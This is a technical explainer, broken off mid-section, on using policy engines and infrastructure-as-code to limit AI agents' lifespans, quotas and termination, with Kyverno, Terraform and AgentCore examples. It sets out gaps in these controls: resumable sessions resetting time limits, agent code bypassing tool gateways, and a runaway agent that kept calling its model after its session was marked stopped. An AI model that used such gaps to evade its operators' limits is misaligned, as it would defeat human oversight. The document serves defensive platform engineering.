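# Policy engines and infrastructure-as-code for governing AI agent lifespans, quotas and termination

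## What do policy engines and infrastructure-as-code do, and which parts of an agent have a lifespan?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools, such as running code, querying a database, sending a message or starting a server. An organisation that runs thousands of agents needs rules on who may create one, how long it may run, how many resources it may use and when it must stop, and people cannot apply these rules by hand at that scale. Platform teams, which run a company's shared computing infrastructure, already write such rules as code for ordinary software and have begun to extend the same tools to agents.

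The two main kinds of tool for governing an agent's lifespan, quotas and termination are infrastructure-as-code and policy engines. Infrastructure-as-code means describing servers, permissions and settings in versioned files, which software uses to build and maintain them. A policy engine is software that takes a request and a set of written rules and returns a decision, such as allow or deny. Both predate today's agents and fit them imperfectly. For example, it is unclear exactly what a rule about an agent's lifespan is meant to end.

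### Four parts that can end separately

An agent that reconciles a company's invoices every night might run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment such as a container or a small virtual machine. Most people mean the sandbox when they talk about shutting an agent down, and it is the easiest part to end because deleting it stops the program.

An agent's requests often belong to a session, a series of related requests grouped under one identifier, and the session can last longer than the machine it began on. If the platform saved the conversation and the unfinished files, a new machine can load them the next morning and continue the work.

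The agent also has an identity, the account it uses to authenticate and receive permissions. Deleting the sandbox does not affect that account. If the agent copied its credentials into a log file or passed them to another process, they keep working until they expire or somebody revokes them.

Another part is the definition, which consists of the template, instructions and settings that software uses to make copies of the agent. If an operator deletes tonight's copy but leaves the definition and its schedule in place, another copy will run tomorrow night.

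Resources the agent created can outlive all four parts. A storage volume, a scheduled job on another service, a rented server or a second agent may keep costing money without anyone knowing.

Sensible time limits for these parts differ by orders of magnitude. A sandbox for one script may need ten minutes, while the account used for nightly invoicing may be legitimate for years, as long as a sponsor (the named person accountable for the agent's purpose) still vouches for it. A rule such as "agents expire after 24 hours" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which part expires.

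### Declared state and the controller loop

Terraform is an infrastructure-as-code tool from HashiCorp. An engineer writes down the infrastructure she wants. Terraform, which acts only when it is run, compares that description with what exists, plans the necessary additions, changes and deletions, and carries out the plan when somebody applies it.

Kubernetes, the open-source system that many organisations use to run containers across a cluster of machines, has programs called controllers that continuously compare the declared state of a system with its actual state and correct any difference. Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares them to a thermostat, which measures the actual temperature and switches equipment on or off to reach the temperature a person has set. In a cluster, each object has a "spec" field that holds its desired state, and a controller watches one or more types of object.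 For instance, when a new job object appears, the job controller instructs the API server, which handles all changes to the cluster, to create pods, the containers that do the work. When the work is finished, the controller marks the job as finished.

If an operator kills a misbehaving agent's pod but leaves the declaration unchanged, the controller detects the missing pod and starts another. To end the agent permanently, the operator has to change the declaration. The same behavior is useful when the declaration includes an expiry time, because the controller can then act on it without human supervision.

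These tools suit web services, which run as many identical copies that hold nothing irreplaceable, so a controller can kill one and start another. The Kubernetes project describes agents, by contrast, as typically isolated, stateful and single. Each has its own workspace, with files and context that exist nowhere else. The project also expects long-lived agents to sit idle most of the time between short bursts of activity. An engineer could approximate such a workload by combining three standard Kubernetes objects for every agent, but the project says that managing this at scale "becomes an operational nightmare".

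Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025) announced Agent Sandbox that November as a formal Kubernetes subproject. It is a set of object types and controllers. A Sandbox object declares one agent environment, and a SandboxTemplate is the blueprint, with resource limits and a base image. A SandboxClaim requests an environment, and a SandboxWarmPool keeps environments already running so that claims can be filled without a fresh start. A fresh start takes only about a second, which is negligible when an engineer deploys a new version of a web service but noticeable when a person is waiting for an agent to answer. Google also mentions users who need tens of thousands of sandboxes in parallel.

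Because of these differences, some habits of web operations don't suit agents. An hour without traffic is a good reason to shut down a web server, but an idle agent may be waiting for a colleague to answer a question. A restart that is harmless to a web service may erase an afternoon of an agent's work. Agents can also create infrastructure themselves. Agent Sandbox's *Overview* lists letting applications and agents call the Sandbox interface from their own code among the project's aims. A request for a new machine may therefore come from a program that can send another a second later, which makes a human approval queue a poor place to set the limit.

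### How a policy engine reaches a decision

The input to a policy engine describes who is making a request, what they want to do and with which settings, usually as structured text such as JSON. The engine checks this input against written rules and returns a decision, sometimes with a reason. Open Policy Agent's *Philosophy* argues for doing this in a separate program. When developers hard-code a policy into each service, they have to change and redeploy those services to update it. If the policy is separate, the people responsible for it can read, version and update it on their own. I think the argument is stronger for agents because the rules change while the agents are running.

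Four engines come up most often, and they differ in scope more than in principle.

Open Policy Agent, or OPA, is the most general. Its rules, written in a language called Rego, can test any structured data, and it has no built-in concept of a cluster, a user or an agent. Besides the input, a rule can use data that other software loads into OPA's memory in advance, such as a list of approved sponsors. This data can be out of date, so a rule that depends on the number of running agents uses the count from the last update. A rule can also fetch current data during evaluation, but the request then has to wait for it.

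Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), deals only with permissions. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, each policy has an effect (permit or forbid), a scope that names the principal, action and resource, and an optional condition. If a permit policy and a forbid policy both apply to a request, the request is denied.

Kubernetes has its own policy engine, ValidatingAdmissionPolicy. Its rules are short expressions in the Common Expression Language (CEL), such as `object.spec.replicas <= 5`, that run inside the API server. Kubernetes (2022) introduced the engine as an alternative to admission webhooks, which are separate services that the API server must call and that teams find burdensome to build and operate. A policy has no effect until an administrator adds a second object, called a binding, which sets where the policy applies and whether a failure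 causes a denial, a warning or an audit entry. Bindings can also supply different numbers to the same rule. An example in Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* allows 3 copies of a service in test environments and 100 elsewhere.

Kyverno, an independent open-source engine, uses the same expression language and builds on the same design. Its *ValidatingPolicy* describes its rule type as a superset of the built-in one. The additions include periodic scans of objects already in the cluster, managed exceptions, lookups of outside data, and checks on files unrelated to Kubernetes. Other Kyverno policy types modify, generate or delete objects.

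For lifecycle rules, an engine's default matters more than its syntax because the default determines what happens to cases the policy author forgot. Cedar denies any request that no policy permits, whereas the two Kubernetes engines reject only requests that fail a matching rule. In Rego, the author writes the default into the policy.

### A decision is not a timer

Open Policy Agent (OPA) "decouples policy decision-making from policy enforcement", according to its *Introduction*. The engine returns an answer, and a separate component, the enforcement point, holds the request until the answer arrives and then allows or blocks it.

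A policy engine cannot by itself enforce a rule that no agent may run for more than eight hours. The agent may be idle at the eighth hour, so the engine receives no request and makes no decision. Something else has to keep the time and delete the machine when the time is up. Consumption limits also depend on code outside the engine. In Microsoft's *Tutorial 01 — Policy Engine*, part of a toolkit for governing agents, one production rule denies a request once the tool-call count exceeds five, but the calling code has to supply the count. The tutorial's list of what the toolkit's own policy middleware includes in the context has the agent, the message, a timestamp, a streaming flag and a message count, but no tool-call count. A team that copies the rule must therefore also find or write the counter.

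Stopping is separate again. A denial blocks one action, while the process that asked for it keeps running and keeps costing money.

Newer features give the policy engine Kyverno some ability to enforce lifespans. *Announcing Kyverno 1.17* (2026), from CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, describes a function that returns the current time, so a rule can now check how far away an expiry date is. Kyverno evaluates such a rule when a request triggers it and during periodic background scans, but the scans only report what they find. Kyverno also has a DeletingPolicy, which removes matching objects on a schedule, according to Kyverno's *Overview*. In this case, a scheduler packaged with the engine provides both a clock and a means of stopping things.

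### Where enforcement can happen

An organisation can place a check at several points between an engineer's file and the monthly bill. Each has access to different information.

The earliest check is on the infrastructure plan. Open Policy Agent's tutorial *Terraform* shows a policy that scores a plan before anybody applies it. Creating an auto-scaling group (a set of servers that grows and shrinks with demand) adds 10 points, deleting one adds 100, and creating a single server adds 1. A plan passes automatically if it scores under 30 and doesn't change access permissions. Creating one group and one server scores 11 and passes, while creating three groups and one server scores 31 and fails. The great advantage of this check is that it happens before any money is spent. But some values are unknown until Terraform applies the plan, and the policy doesn't check anything created by another route.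 It also scores each plan separately, so an agent could pass with three 11-point plans even though they total 33.

Admission control comes next. A Kubernetes cluster runs this check before it accepts a new or changed object. The rule has access to the complete object, its previous version if there is one, and the requester's identity. It applies whether the request came from a deployment pipeline, an engineer's terminal or an agent. It does not cover what happens inside the container afterwards, so a pod that passed admission can call an expensive model for a week without triggering another check.

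A gateway for tool calls fills part of that gap. AWS made such a control generally available in March 2026. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), the gateway intercepts traffic between agents and their tools and evaluates every request against Cedar policies, outside the agent's own code. A rule can test a call's parameters, such as the amount of a refund, and attributes from the agent's access token. Kyverno can also be used at this point, since it has a server that answers authorization requests from the Envoy proxy. However, if the sandbox has open internet access, code that the agent writes can bypass the gateway and contact a service directly. A gateway also has nothing to evaluate when an agent hangs and makes no calls.

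Middleware sits closer still, inside the agent's process. Microsoft's toolkit checks its policies before each invocation and, if they deny it, returns the reason and ends the invocation before the agent executes. A separate layer compares each tool call with lists of allowed and forbidden tools. Middleware can examine messages that may never reach a gateway. But its protection is the easiest to lose, because every team has to install it in every agent, and a program that the agent launches outside the framework runs without it.

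The identity system issues the agent's credentials and is the only component that can cut off access everywhere at once, including for copies of the agent that nobody has located. It records who requested a token and when, but little about what the holder then did. Many services accept a token until it expires without checking with the identity system again, so disabling an account can take effect late. Short-lived tokens reduce this delay.

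Billing is the last check and the broadest. It covers everything that costs money, including forgotten servers and orphaned databases as well as the agent, however they were created. But billing data arrives after the spending, often hours later, and seldom identifies the action responsible. It is therefore poorly suited to stopping an agent that is spending quickly, though it is useful for finding what the earlier checks missed.

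### One rule from pull request to cluster

A small rule shows how these pieces fit. By default an Agent Sandbox environment has no end date. Agent Sandbox's *Runtime API* defines an optional field, `shutdownTime`, and a sandbox without it runs until somebody deletes it. The following Kyverno policy makes the field compulsory in a cluster with only the core Agent Sandbox components:

```yaml
apiVersion: policies.kyverno.io/v1
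kind: ValidatingPolicy
metadata:
  name: require-sandbox-expiry
spec:
  validationActions: [Deny]
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
      - apiGroups: ['agents.x-k8s.io']
        apiVersions: ['v1beta1']
        operations: [CREATE, UPDATE]
        resources: ['sandboxes']
  validations:
    - message: 'Set spec.shutdownTime: every sandbox needs an expiry.'
      expression: 'has(object.spec.shutdownTime)'
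```

The middle block selects the requests to check, and the last line is the test. Older examples use a type called ClusterPolicy, which Kyverno (2026) deprecated in August 2026 and scheduled for removal in the next release.

An engineer opens a pull request, a proposed change to the team's shared files, that adds a sandbox for the invoice agent but forgets the expiry. The team's automated tests run Kyverno's command-line tool over the file with this same policy, and the test fails with the message above. If she ignores the test and sends the file straight to the cluster, the API server holds her request and passes it to Kyverno, which evaluates the expression and denies the request, so the cluster creates nothing. If Kyverno is down or slow, the API server waits ten seconds by default, and then a separate setting determines whether the request fails or goes through. If the team has set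 it to let requests through, the expiry rule isn't enforced when Kyverno doesn't respond in time.

She adds a shutdown time eight hours ahead. Both checks now pass, which ends Kyverno's part in admitting the sandbox. The API server stores the object, and the Agent Sandbox controller starts the pod. Eight hours later, the controller compares the clock with the stored time and deletes the pod, with no policy decision involved.

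The rule covers updates as well as creation, because otherwise anyone could remove the field after the sandbox started. Sandboxes that predate the rule keep running, but the cluster rejects any edit to them that doesn't also add an expiry. Kyverno's background scan will list these sandboxes in a report without deleting them. A cautious team would start in log-only mode, with `Audit` in place of `Deny`, to see how many there are.

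The expression also checks only that a shutdown time is present. A shutdown time in 2099 passes, and so does a daily update that postpones the shutdown by a day. Kyverno's time function can limit how far ahead the date is set, but a limit on the sandbox's total lifespan has to be measured from its creation.

The policy causes a larger problem when a cluster also uses templates, claims and warm pools. Templates have no expiry field, so the sandboxes that a warm pool creates have no `shutdownTime`. The policy would reject them all, and the pool would never fill. A claim has its own expiry in `spec.lifecycle.shutdownTime`, but Agent Sandbox does not copy it to the underlying sandbox, so a rule about sandboxes does not check it. The policy therefore needs to exempt sandboxes that the project's own controller creates, and a second rule needs to require an expiry on claims.

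Even then, the second rule, which denies claims without an expiry, would break some correct programs. The Python library for Agent Sandbox can set an expiry when it creates a claim. The Go library can't do this yet, and the example in the Agent Sandbox guide creates the claim first and adds the expiry in a later update. The rule would reject the new claim even though the program was about to add an expiry. Go users would have to build the claim themselves with the expiry included, or the platform team would have to allow claims to exist briefly without one and use something else to delete those that never get one.

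## How is a maximum lifespan enforced, and what must end with it?

A maximum lifespan limits how long something may exist, counted from its creation whether or not it is busy. The invoice agent's sandbox had one, set by its shutdown time. But if the deadline ends only the machine, the agent can sometimes resume the next morning with its disk, session and account intact.

### What Agent Sandbox deletes at the deadline

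The `shutdownTime` field holds a date and time, not a duration. When that time passes, the Agent Sandbox controller deletes the pod and the network service that gives it an address. If the `shutdownPolicy` field is set to `Retain`, the default, the Sandbox object stays in the cluster with the reason `SandboxExpired`, so an operator can see why the agent stopped. If it is set to `Delete`, the controller removes the object too.

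This choice also determines what happens to the disks. According to the Agent Sandbox documentation, volumes that the controller creates from the sandbox's own templates belong to the Sandbox object, so they survive under `Retain` and disappear under `Delete`. A team that sets an expiry and keeps the default `Retain` policy stops paying for processors but keeps paying for storage. Under `Delete`, the team loses any file the agent had not copied elsewhere. According to Google Cloud's *Manage Agent Sandbox storage*, a disk that somebody created separately and attached to the sandbox remains after an operator deletes the sandbox, so somebody has to remember to delete the disk too.

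Programs that take a sandbox from a warm pool set the expiry on their claim, and the claim's controller deletes the sandbox at that time. Claims also have a timer that sandboxes lack, `ttlSecondsAfterFinished`, which Agent Sandbox introduced in *kubernetes-sigs/agent-sandbox v0.4.3*. It starts when the pod succeeds or fails. With a value of 600, the claim expires ten minutes after the pod finishes, whether the script took three minutes or five hours. This is convenient for jobs of unpredictable length, but it doesn't enforce a maximum lifespan, because a script that hangs never starts the timer.

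Neither timer is exact. The example programs in the Agent Sandbox guide give the controller three extra seconds before checking that a sandbox is gone. Cua, a sandbox provider for agents, advises users to check that the resources are gone after expiry, because the deadline only starts the deletion. If the controller is down at the deadline, the pod keeps running until the controller returns. A few extra seconds don't matter to the bill, but they can matter if the deadline is there to limit an agent's access to something sensitive.

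### How a finished agent becomes a zombie

The after-finish timer also depends on a setting that looks unrelated. Every Kubernetes pod has a `restartPolicy`, which determines whether a container starts again after it exits. Agent Sandbox sets out how the three possible values interact with cleanup:

| `restartPolicy` | When the container exits | Does the after-finish timer start? | Does `shutdownTime` work? | Risk if no expiry is set |
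|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Never` | It stays stopped | Yes | Yes | Low |
| `OnFailure` | It restarts after an error and stays stopped after a clean exit | Only after a clean exit | Yes | Medium |
| `Always` (the Kubernetes default) | It restarts after any exit | Never | Yes | High |

Suppose a claim has an after-finish timer of ten minutes and nobody has set a restart policy. The agent's script completes its work and exits without an error. Because the default restart policy is `Always`, Kubernetes starts the container again. The pod therefore never reaches the "succeeded" or "failed" phase, the claim never receives the condition that marks it as finished, and the timer never starts. The sandbox keeps using resources until somebody deletes it by hand, which the project calls a zombie sandbox. The restart may also repeat the agent's work, which can be worse than wasting money. If the container's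 start command is "process last night's invoices", the agent may process them twice.

A container that runs out of memory as it starts gets stuck in a similar way. Kubernetes keeps restarting it at growing intervals, and the pod never counts as failed.

The optional setting `failedPodPolicy: Recreate` can bring the problem back even under `Never`. With this setting, the controller replaces a failed pod and keeps its disks, which is useful when a long-running agent loses its machine. But the controller also keeps replacing the pod if the program fails every time. It waits five seconds before the first replacement and doubles the wait each time, up to five minutes, so a broken agent can end up getting about a dozen new pods an hour indefinitely.

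The project recommends `Never` for single scripts and `OnFailure` with a `shutdownTime` for coding agents and other long-running work. It advises never using `Always` without a `shutdownTime`. A platform team can enforce some of this with an admission rule that rejects any template without an explicit restart policy.

### A rule that caps the deadline

The Kyverno policy for the invoice agent required a shutdown time and accepted any date, including one in 2099. Replacing its `validations` block with the following lines caps the lifespan at eight hours:

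```yaml
  variables:
    - name: created
      expression: >-
        has(object.metadata.creationTimestamp)
        ? timestamp(object.metadata.creationTimestamp)
        : time.now()
  validations:
    - message: 'Set spec.shutdownTime to at most 8 hours after creation.'
      expression: >-
        has(object.spec.shutdownTime) &&
        timestamp(object.spec.shutdownTime) - variables.created <= duration('8h')
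```

The variable takes the sandbox's creation time, or the current time if the sandbox has no creation time. Suppose an engineer creates a sandbox at 09:00 with a shutdown time of 13:00. At 12:30 she moves the shutdown to 16:00, seven hours after creation, and the cluster accepts the change. At 15:30 she tries to move it to 20:00, and the cluster refuses because that is eleven hours after creation and the limit is eight. If the rule measured from the current time, she could keep extending the sandbox indefinitely.

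Instead of rejecting a request that has no expiry, a policy can insert a default. Kyverno's MutatingPolicy type can add a field to an object before the cluster checks it. This would allow the Go programs that create a claim first and add its expiry afterwards to keep working. The policy would give the new claim eight hours, and the program's later update could shorten that. But engineers who don't know about the default would lose their files after eight hours without warning, whereas a rejection comes immediately, with a message explaining what to do.

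Objects that slipped past admission need a sweep. Kyverno's current tool for this is DeletingPolicy. It replaces the older CleanupPolicy, which Kyverno is retiring along with ClusterPolicy. This one deletes any claim that still has no expiry after 15 minutes:

```yaml
apiVersion: policies.kyverno.io/v1
kind: DeletingPolicy
metadata:
  name: remove-claims-without-expiry
spec:
  schedule: '*/5 * * * *'
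  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
      - apiGroups: ['extensions.agents.x-k8s.io']
        apiVersions: ['v1beta1']
        resources: ['sandboxclaims']
  conditions:
    - name: no-expiry-after-15-minutes
      expression: >-
        (!has(object.spec.lifecycle) ||
        !has(object.spec.lifecycle.shutdownTime)) &&
        time.now() - timestamp(object.metadata.creationTimestamp) > duration('15m')
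```

The cleanup runs every five minutes, so a claim without a deadline lasts between 15 and 20 minutes. According to Kyverno's *DeletingPolicy*, the shortest possible interval is one minute, and Kyverno records an event for each deletion, naming the policy and the deleted object. Kyverno's cleanup controller cannot delete claims unless it has explicit permission to list, watch and delete them. The policy's `Orphan` option deletes an object but leaves its dependents, so deleting a claim this way could leave a sandbox running without an owner.

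Kyverno can also delete a single object by label. Kyverno's *Cleanup Policy* describes a reserved label, `cleanup.kyverno.io/ttl`, whose value is a date or a duration such as `4h`. Kyverno looks for expired labels once a minute by default. A value in an unrecognised format produces a warning, so a typo can leave an object without a working deadline. The label suits configuration files, secrets and other leftover objects that have no expiry field. Anyone who can edit an object's labels can remove this one, so the platform team needs a validation rule to prevent that.

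All of these rules measure time from the creation of a single Kubernetes object, so a person or program that deletes the sandbox at 16:59 and creates an identical one at 17:00 gets another eight hours.

### The two timers in AgentCore

On Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime, AWS's hosted service for running agents, a fresh machine with a fresh clock is part of the normal design. The service gives each session its own microVM, a small virtual machine that starts quickly. Customers who need more time or a graphics processor can choose a compute type called Instances, which runs sessions on larger servers in the customer's own AWS account. AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lifecycle settings* defines two timers:

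| Setting | Default | Ceiling on microVMs | Ceiling on Instances | Does a new request reset it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `idleRuntimeSessionTimeout` | 900 seconds (15 minutes) | 28,800 seconds (8 hours) | 1,209,600 seconds (14 days) | Yes |
| `maxLifetime` | 28,800 seconds (8 hours) | 28,800 seconds (8 hours) | 1,209,600 seconds (14 days) | No |

Each request to a session restarts its idle timeout, and an agent can report background work so the service doesn't treat it as idle. The `maxLifetime` clock starts when AgentCore creates the machine, and nothing resets it. Both limits must be at least 60 seconds, and the idle timeout can't exceed the maximum lifetime. Termination can take up to 15 seconds after either runs out.

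On Instances, the capacity provider, a reusable template for the servers, has its own `maxLifetime`, and AWS rejects any runtime set to a higher value. This lets the platform team that owns the servers limit the lifetimes set by the teams that write the agents. According to AWS's *Instances*, only a capacity provider's description can be edited after creation, so changing the cap means making a copy with a different `maxLifetime`.

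Teams can also set both timers in CloudFormation, AWS's infrastructure-as-code tool, and change them without interrupting the runtime. The AWS reference for these fields still lists a maximum of 28,800 seconds (8 hours), so a template that sets 14 days may fail validation even though the service accepts that value.

A maximum well below the ceiling is useful even for well-behaved agents, because a running session keeps the code that was current when its machine started. An agent whose machine can last 14 days can keep running a faulty version for up to two weeks after the team deploys the fix.

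Neither the idle timeout nor the maximum lifetime gives much protection against an agent that is busy doing the wrong thing. *Runaway Agent Issue*, a customer's bug report about AgentCore, describes a failing script that sent its error message back to a coding agent as a new prompt. The agent answered, and the script failed again. The idle timeout did not stop the loop because the agent was never idle. The loop cost $72.67 in about 58 minutes before the operators stopped it. At that rate, the default maximum lifetime of eight hours would have allowed about $600 of spending.

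### A four-hour limit with no end

Suppose a company sets `maxLifetime` to 14,400 seconds to limit its agents to four hours. A research agent begins a session at 09:00 on Monday, and requests arrive every few minutes. At 13:00 AgentCore terminates the machine.

At 13:05 a scheduled job sends another request with the same session identifier. According to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*, a stopped session becomes active again on its next request. AgentCore provides a new machine with the same settings, whose clock starts at zero. This machine can run until 17:05, and the next request can start another. If the gaps between machines are short, six machines a day keep the agent running almost continuously. After 30 days the session has used 180 machines and about 720 hours, although no machine exceeded the four-hour limit.

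A session that uses *n* machines, each limited to *L* hours, can run for up to *nL* hours, and neither timer limits *n*. The session remains valid until somebody deletes the runtime it belongs to.

Which data the agent keeps between machines depends on its storage. By default, a new microVM starts with an empty disk. With the session storage described in AWS's *Persist session state across stop/resume with a filesystem configuration (Preview)*, the service copies the agent's files to durable storage while the agent works and restores them on the next machine. The files expire after 14 days without a request, so a job that calls the agent once a week keeps them from expiring. On Instances, AWS keeps the session's disks when it stops the server and reattaches them on the next request, until somebody deletes the session.

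This is a sensible design for someone who wants to resume Tuesday's work on Wednesday. Microsoft's hosted agents on Azure Foundry also restore their files automatically when a session resumes (InfoQ, 2026). However, sessions in the web browsers that AgentCore rents out for agents to control cannot be restarted once stopped, according to AWS's *StopBrowserSession*. Whoever writes a lifespan rule has to find out whether the sessions it covers can be resumed after they stop.

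### An expiry that survives the machine

A stored date can limit the agent's total life if a new machine can't reset it and it is checked before the session gets new compute. AWS leaves this to its customers. AgentCore doesn't record which user owns which session, and AWS tells customers to put rules such as a maximum number of sessions per user in their own backend, the program that passes requests to the agent.

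The backend can keep a record for each session, with an expiry that it writes only once, at the start. Before each call, it looks up the record and refuses the call if the record is missing or the expiry has passed. In the example, a session that expires at 17:00 on Friday gets no new machine after that time, however many it had during the week.

A check at the start of each request doesn't stop a machine that is still running at the deadline. If the old machine has stopped and a request arrives at 16:50 on Friday, the session is still valid, so AgentCore starts a new machine whose four-hour limit ends at 20:50. The backend can't shorten that limit for one session because `maxLifetime` applies to the whole runtime, so it has to schedule an explicit stop for 17:00. AWS's *Stop a running session* describes this operation, which requires the session's identifier. AWS recommends that applications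 keep track of their active sessions themselves. The customer in the runaway case found no way to list running sessions, so the backend's records may be the only complete list.

Callers can still get around the check in two ways. Another program with permission to call the runtime can skip the backend, so it is safer to give that permission only to the backend. A caller can also open a new session under a new identifier. The new session starts without the old session's files, but the agent loses little if it keeps its notes in a shared database.

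A limit on the agent as a whole therefore belongs on its identity. If the agent's account has an end date, the identity system stops issuing tokens after that date. A new machine can still start under a new session, but it can't sign in to anything. Only a sponsor can extend the date.

### Fixed deadlines and renewable leases

A fixed deadline has to be long enough for the slowest legitimate run, so an abandoned agent wastes most of it. If a sandbox has an eight-hour limit and its user closes her laptop after ten minutes, the sandbox runs for another seven hours and fifty minutes.

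A lease is a short permission to run that somebody has to keep renewing. With a 30-minute lease renewed every ten minutes, an abandoned sandbox ends within half an hour of the last renewal, while a useful one continues for as long as users need it. Agent Sandbox has no lease field, but a program can get the same effect by repeatedly setting `shutdownTime` to half an hour from the current time. The eight-hour rule still applies to each update, so renewals can't extend the sandbox's life past a fixed limit. Combining a lease with a fixed limit seems the best default for interactive agents.

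If an agent's own process renews its lease, an agent stuck in a loop renews as reliably as one doing useful work. It is better to tie renewal to something that shows the result is still needed, such as the user's open browser window or the queue that still holds the job. Unlike fixed deadlines, leases also depend on a renewal service. If that service is down for half an hour, every lease in the cluster runs out and healthy agents stop together.

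Terraform users can set either a fixed end date or an inactivity limit for infrastructure outside the cluster. HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted version, groups resources into workspaces and can destroy everything in a workspace automatically. HashiCorp's *Destroy infrastructure resources and delete workspaces* describes both settings. Inactivity means that Terraform's record of the infrastructure hasn't changed. Any run that updates the record restarts the countdown, so an agent that adjusts a server every night keeps a workspace with a two-day inactivity limit running indefinitely.

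The fixed date also works only once. After the destruction, HCP Terraform clears the date but keeps the workspace and its configuration, so a later Terraform run can rebuild the same servers with no deadline. The inactivity setting stays in force after each destruction, so it also covers the rebuilt servers.

For many workspaces, HashiCorp's *Ephemeral workspaces* recommends setting the timeout in the Terraform code that creates them or placing them in a dedicated project with a default timeout. It also recommends reminders 24 and 12 hours before destruction. A project default does not cap a workspace's lifespan, because the workspace's owner can override it, as HashiCorp's *HCP Terraform adds run queue visibility and new ephemeral workspace features* explains. Automatic destruction runs without approval, and HashiCorp recommends it only for development environments.

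Other products can still require approval before destroying expired infrastructure. Scalr, a competing service for running Terraform, offers lifetimes of one, two, seven or 14 days. According to Scalr's *Ephemeral Workspaces*, the destroy run stops if it violates an Open Policy Agent policy, and it waits for a person's approval if automatic approval is off. A policy written to prevent accidents can therefore keep expired infrastructure running, so expiry runs need a separate rule. For example, the scoring policy in Open Policy Agent's Terraform tutorial fails any plan that deletes an auto-scaling group, so a workspace with such a group would not be destroyed at expiry unless someone intervened.

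### An order for shutting an agent down

When tonight's sandbox expires, the invoice agent's account and definition stay because the agent will run again tomorrow. Retiring the agent for good has to end everything, including the account and definition. AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP01 Define an agent lifecycle with clear SME ownership, testing, and governance* recommends automating retirement with a runbook that removes resources, revokes permissions, updates the registry of agents and notifies dependent systems. It also recommends identifying those systems in advance, since another team's reports may rely on the agent's output.

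A workable order is to stop new work, save state, revoke credentials, stop compute, delete the resources the agent created and update the registry. This order keeps the steps from interfering with each other.

To stop new work, a team must turn off the schedule, remove the agent from whatever sends it requests, and change the definition so that no controller starts another copy. If the team skips these steps, the agent restarts or never stops. In the runaway case, AgentCore tried to back up the agent's disk before killing its container. The agent was still looping and kept writing to the disk, so the backup never completed and the container kept running.

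Saving state comes next, while the agent still has permission to write its results. Without this step, unfinished work is lost when the disk is deleted. The step should have a time limit, perhaps five minutes, because an agent that can't save would otherwise delay its own shutdown. AgentCore writes any remaining files to durable storage during a graceful shutdown, and AWS warns customers to let an explicit stop finish before they resume the session.

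Revoking credentials before stopping the machine greatly limits what the machine can do if the stop fails. In the runaway case, the operators called the stop operation and received an error that the session didn't exist or had already ended. AgentCore had marked the session as terminated, but the container kept calling the model.

Revocation takes effect late wherever services check tokens locally, as the security firm ERNW explains for Microsoft's identity service, Entra, in *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026). Tokens usually last 60 to 90 minutes, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026). Microsoft's continuous access evaluation is faster because it notifies services when an account is disabled, so they can reject its tokens early. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*,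 this method covers programs' accounts only for requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data, and excludes managed identities, the accounts that Azure creates and manages for its own resources. Where this method doesn't apply, the team should assume that the agent has access for up to 90 minutes after revocation.

The compute can then be shut down. On Kubernetes, that means deleting the declared object, not just the pod, and then checking that the pod is gone.

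The resources that the agent created are the hardest to find. The cleanup program needs a list of them, and its own account to delete them, because the agent's account no longer works. The most practical way to keep the list is for the platform to label each resource at creation, since nobody can reconstruct afterwards which of 400 storage volumes belonged to which agent. Order matters within this step too. The team should destroy the infrastructure before deleting its Terraform workspace, because deleting the workspace leaves the servers in place and Terraform loses track of them. Somebody then has to find and delete them by hand in the cloud provider's console. On AgentCore Instances, stopping a session keeps its disks, and only deleting the session removes them.

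The team updates the registry entry last, so that "decommissioned" means somebody has checked that nothing is still running. If the team updates it too early, nobody looks for the servers that are still up, and if the team forgets it, the next person to investigate an incident wastes time looking for an agent that no longer exists.

### Disabling an identity in an emergency

When an agent is doing damage, the order changes, and operators cut its access first and deal with its unfinished work later. They delete nothing, because they will want the disk and logs to find out what happened.

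In the runaway case, stopping the session and updating the runtime had both failed, so the operators added a rule to the agent's AWS role that denied it access to the model. The change took effect in 30 to 60 seconds, the agent's next call failed, and the loop ended. The rule also broke every other session that used the same role. The bug report recommends giving each runtime its own role and knowing that role's name in advance.

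Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains how an administrator can disable a single agent identity in Entra, disable a blueprint (the template from which Entra creates agent identities), or block every agent in the organisation with Conditional Access, Entra's policy engine for sign-ins. The organisation-wide block needs separate policies to stop agents that sign in with their own identities, agents that use a user account, and people signing in to agents. An administrator who enables only the first leaves agents with user accounts running. Some older agents from Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry have ordinary application accounts, so a block on agent identities doesn't apply to them.

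Microsoft recommends trying these policies in report-only mode, its name for log-only mode, before enforcing them. That isn't realistic during an incident, so it makes sense to create and test them beforehand, so that only enforcement has to be turned on when an incident occurs.

All of these measures stop the agent from getting new tokens, but tokens it already holds may still work, as Microsoft's *Deactivate an app registration* notes for ordinary applications. If the agent reaches its model with a separate key, it can also keep planning and retrying. An operator who has disabled the identity therefore still has to stop the compute.

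In an emergency, disabling a blueprint is better than deleting it. According to Microsoft, Entra removes the agent identities under a deleted blueprint in a background task that may run hours or days later. Administrators have 30 days to undo the deletion, but once the task has run they must restore each identity separately. Disabling leaves everything in place and is easy to reverse.

A program that creates agent identities under its own permissions can have at most 250 per blueprint, and deleted identities count toward that limit until Entra permanently removes them after 30 days. A team that creates an identity for each run and deletes it afterwards can therefore sustain only about eight runs a day, unless it also forces permanent deletion. For short jobs, it makes more sense to keep one identity for the agent and give each run its own short-lived token.

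Microsoft warns that a long block on agent identities may lead teams to build agents on generic application accounts instead, where administrators can't easily distinguish them from other programs.

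## How can a policy engine hold an agent to a quota?

At the rate in the AgentCore bug report, a looping agent could spend about $600 before an eight-hour maximum lifespan ended it. A quota, which limits the use of resources such as processors, tool calls, money or the number of agents, could stop it much earlier. Quotas are easiest to enforce on things a system already counts.

### Counting sandboxes and processors

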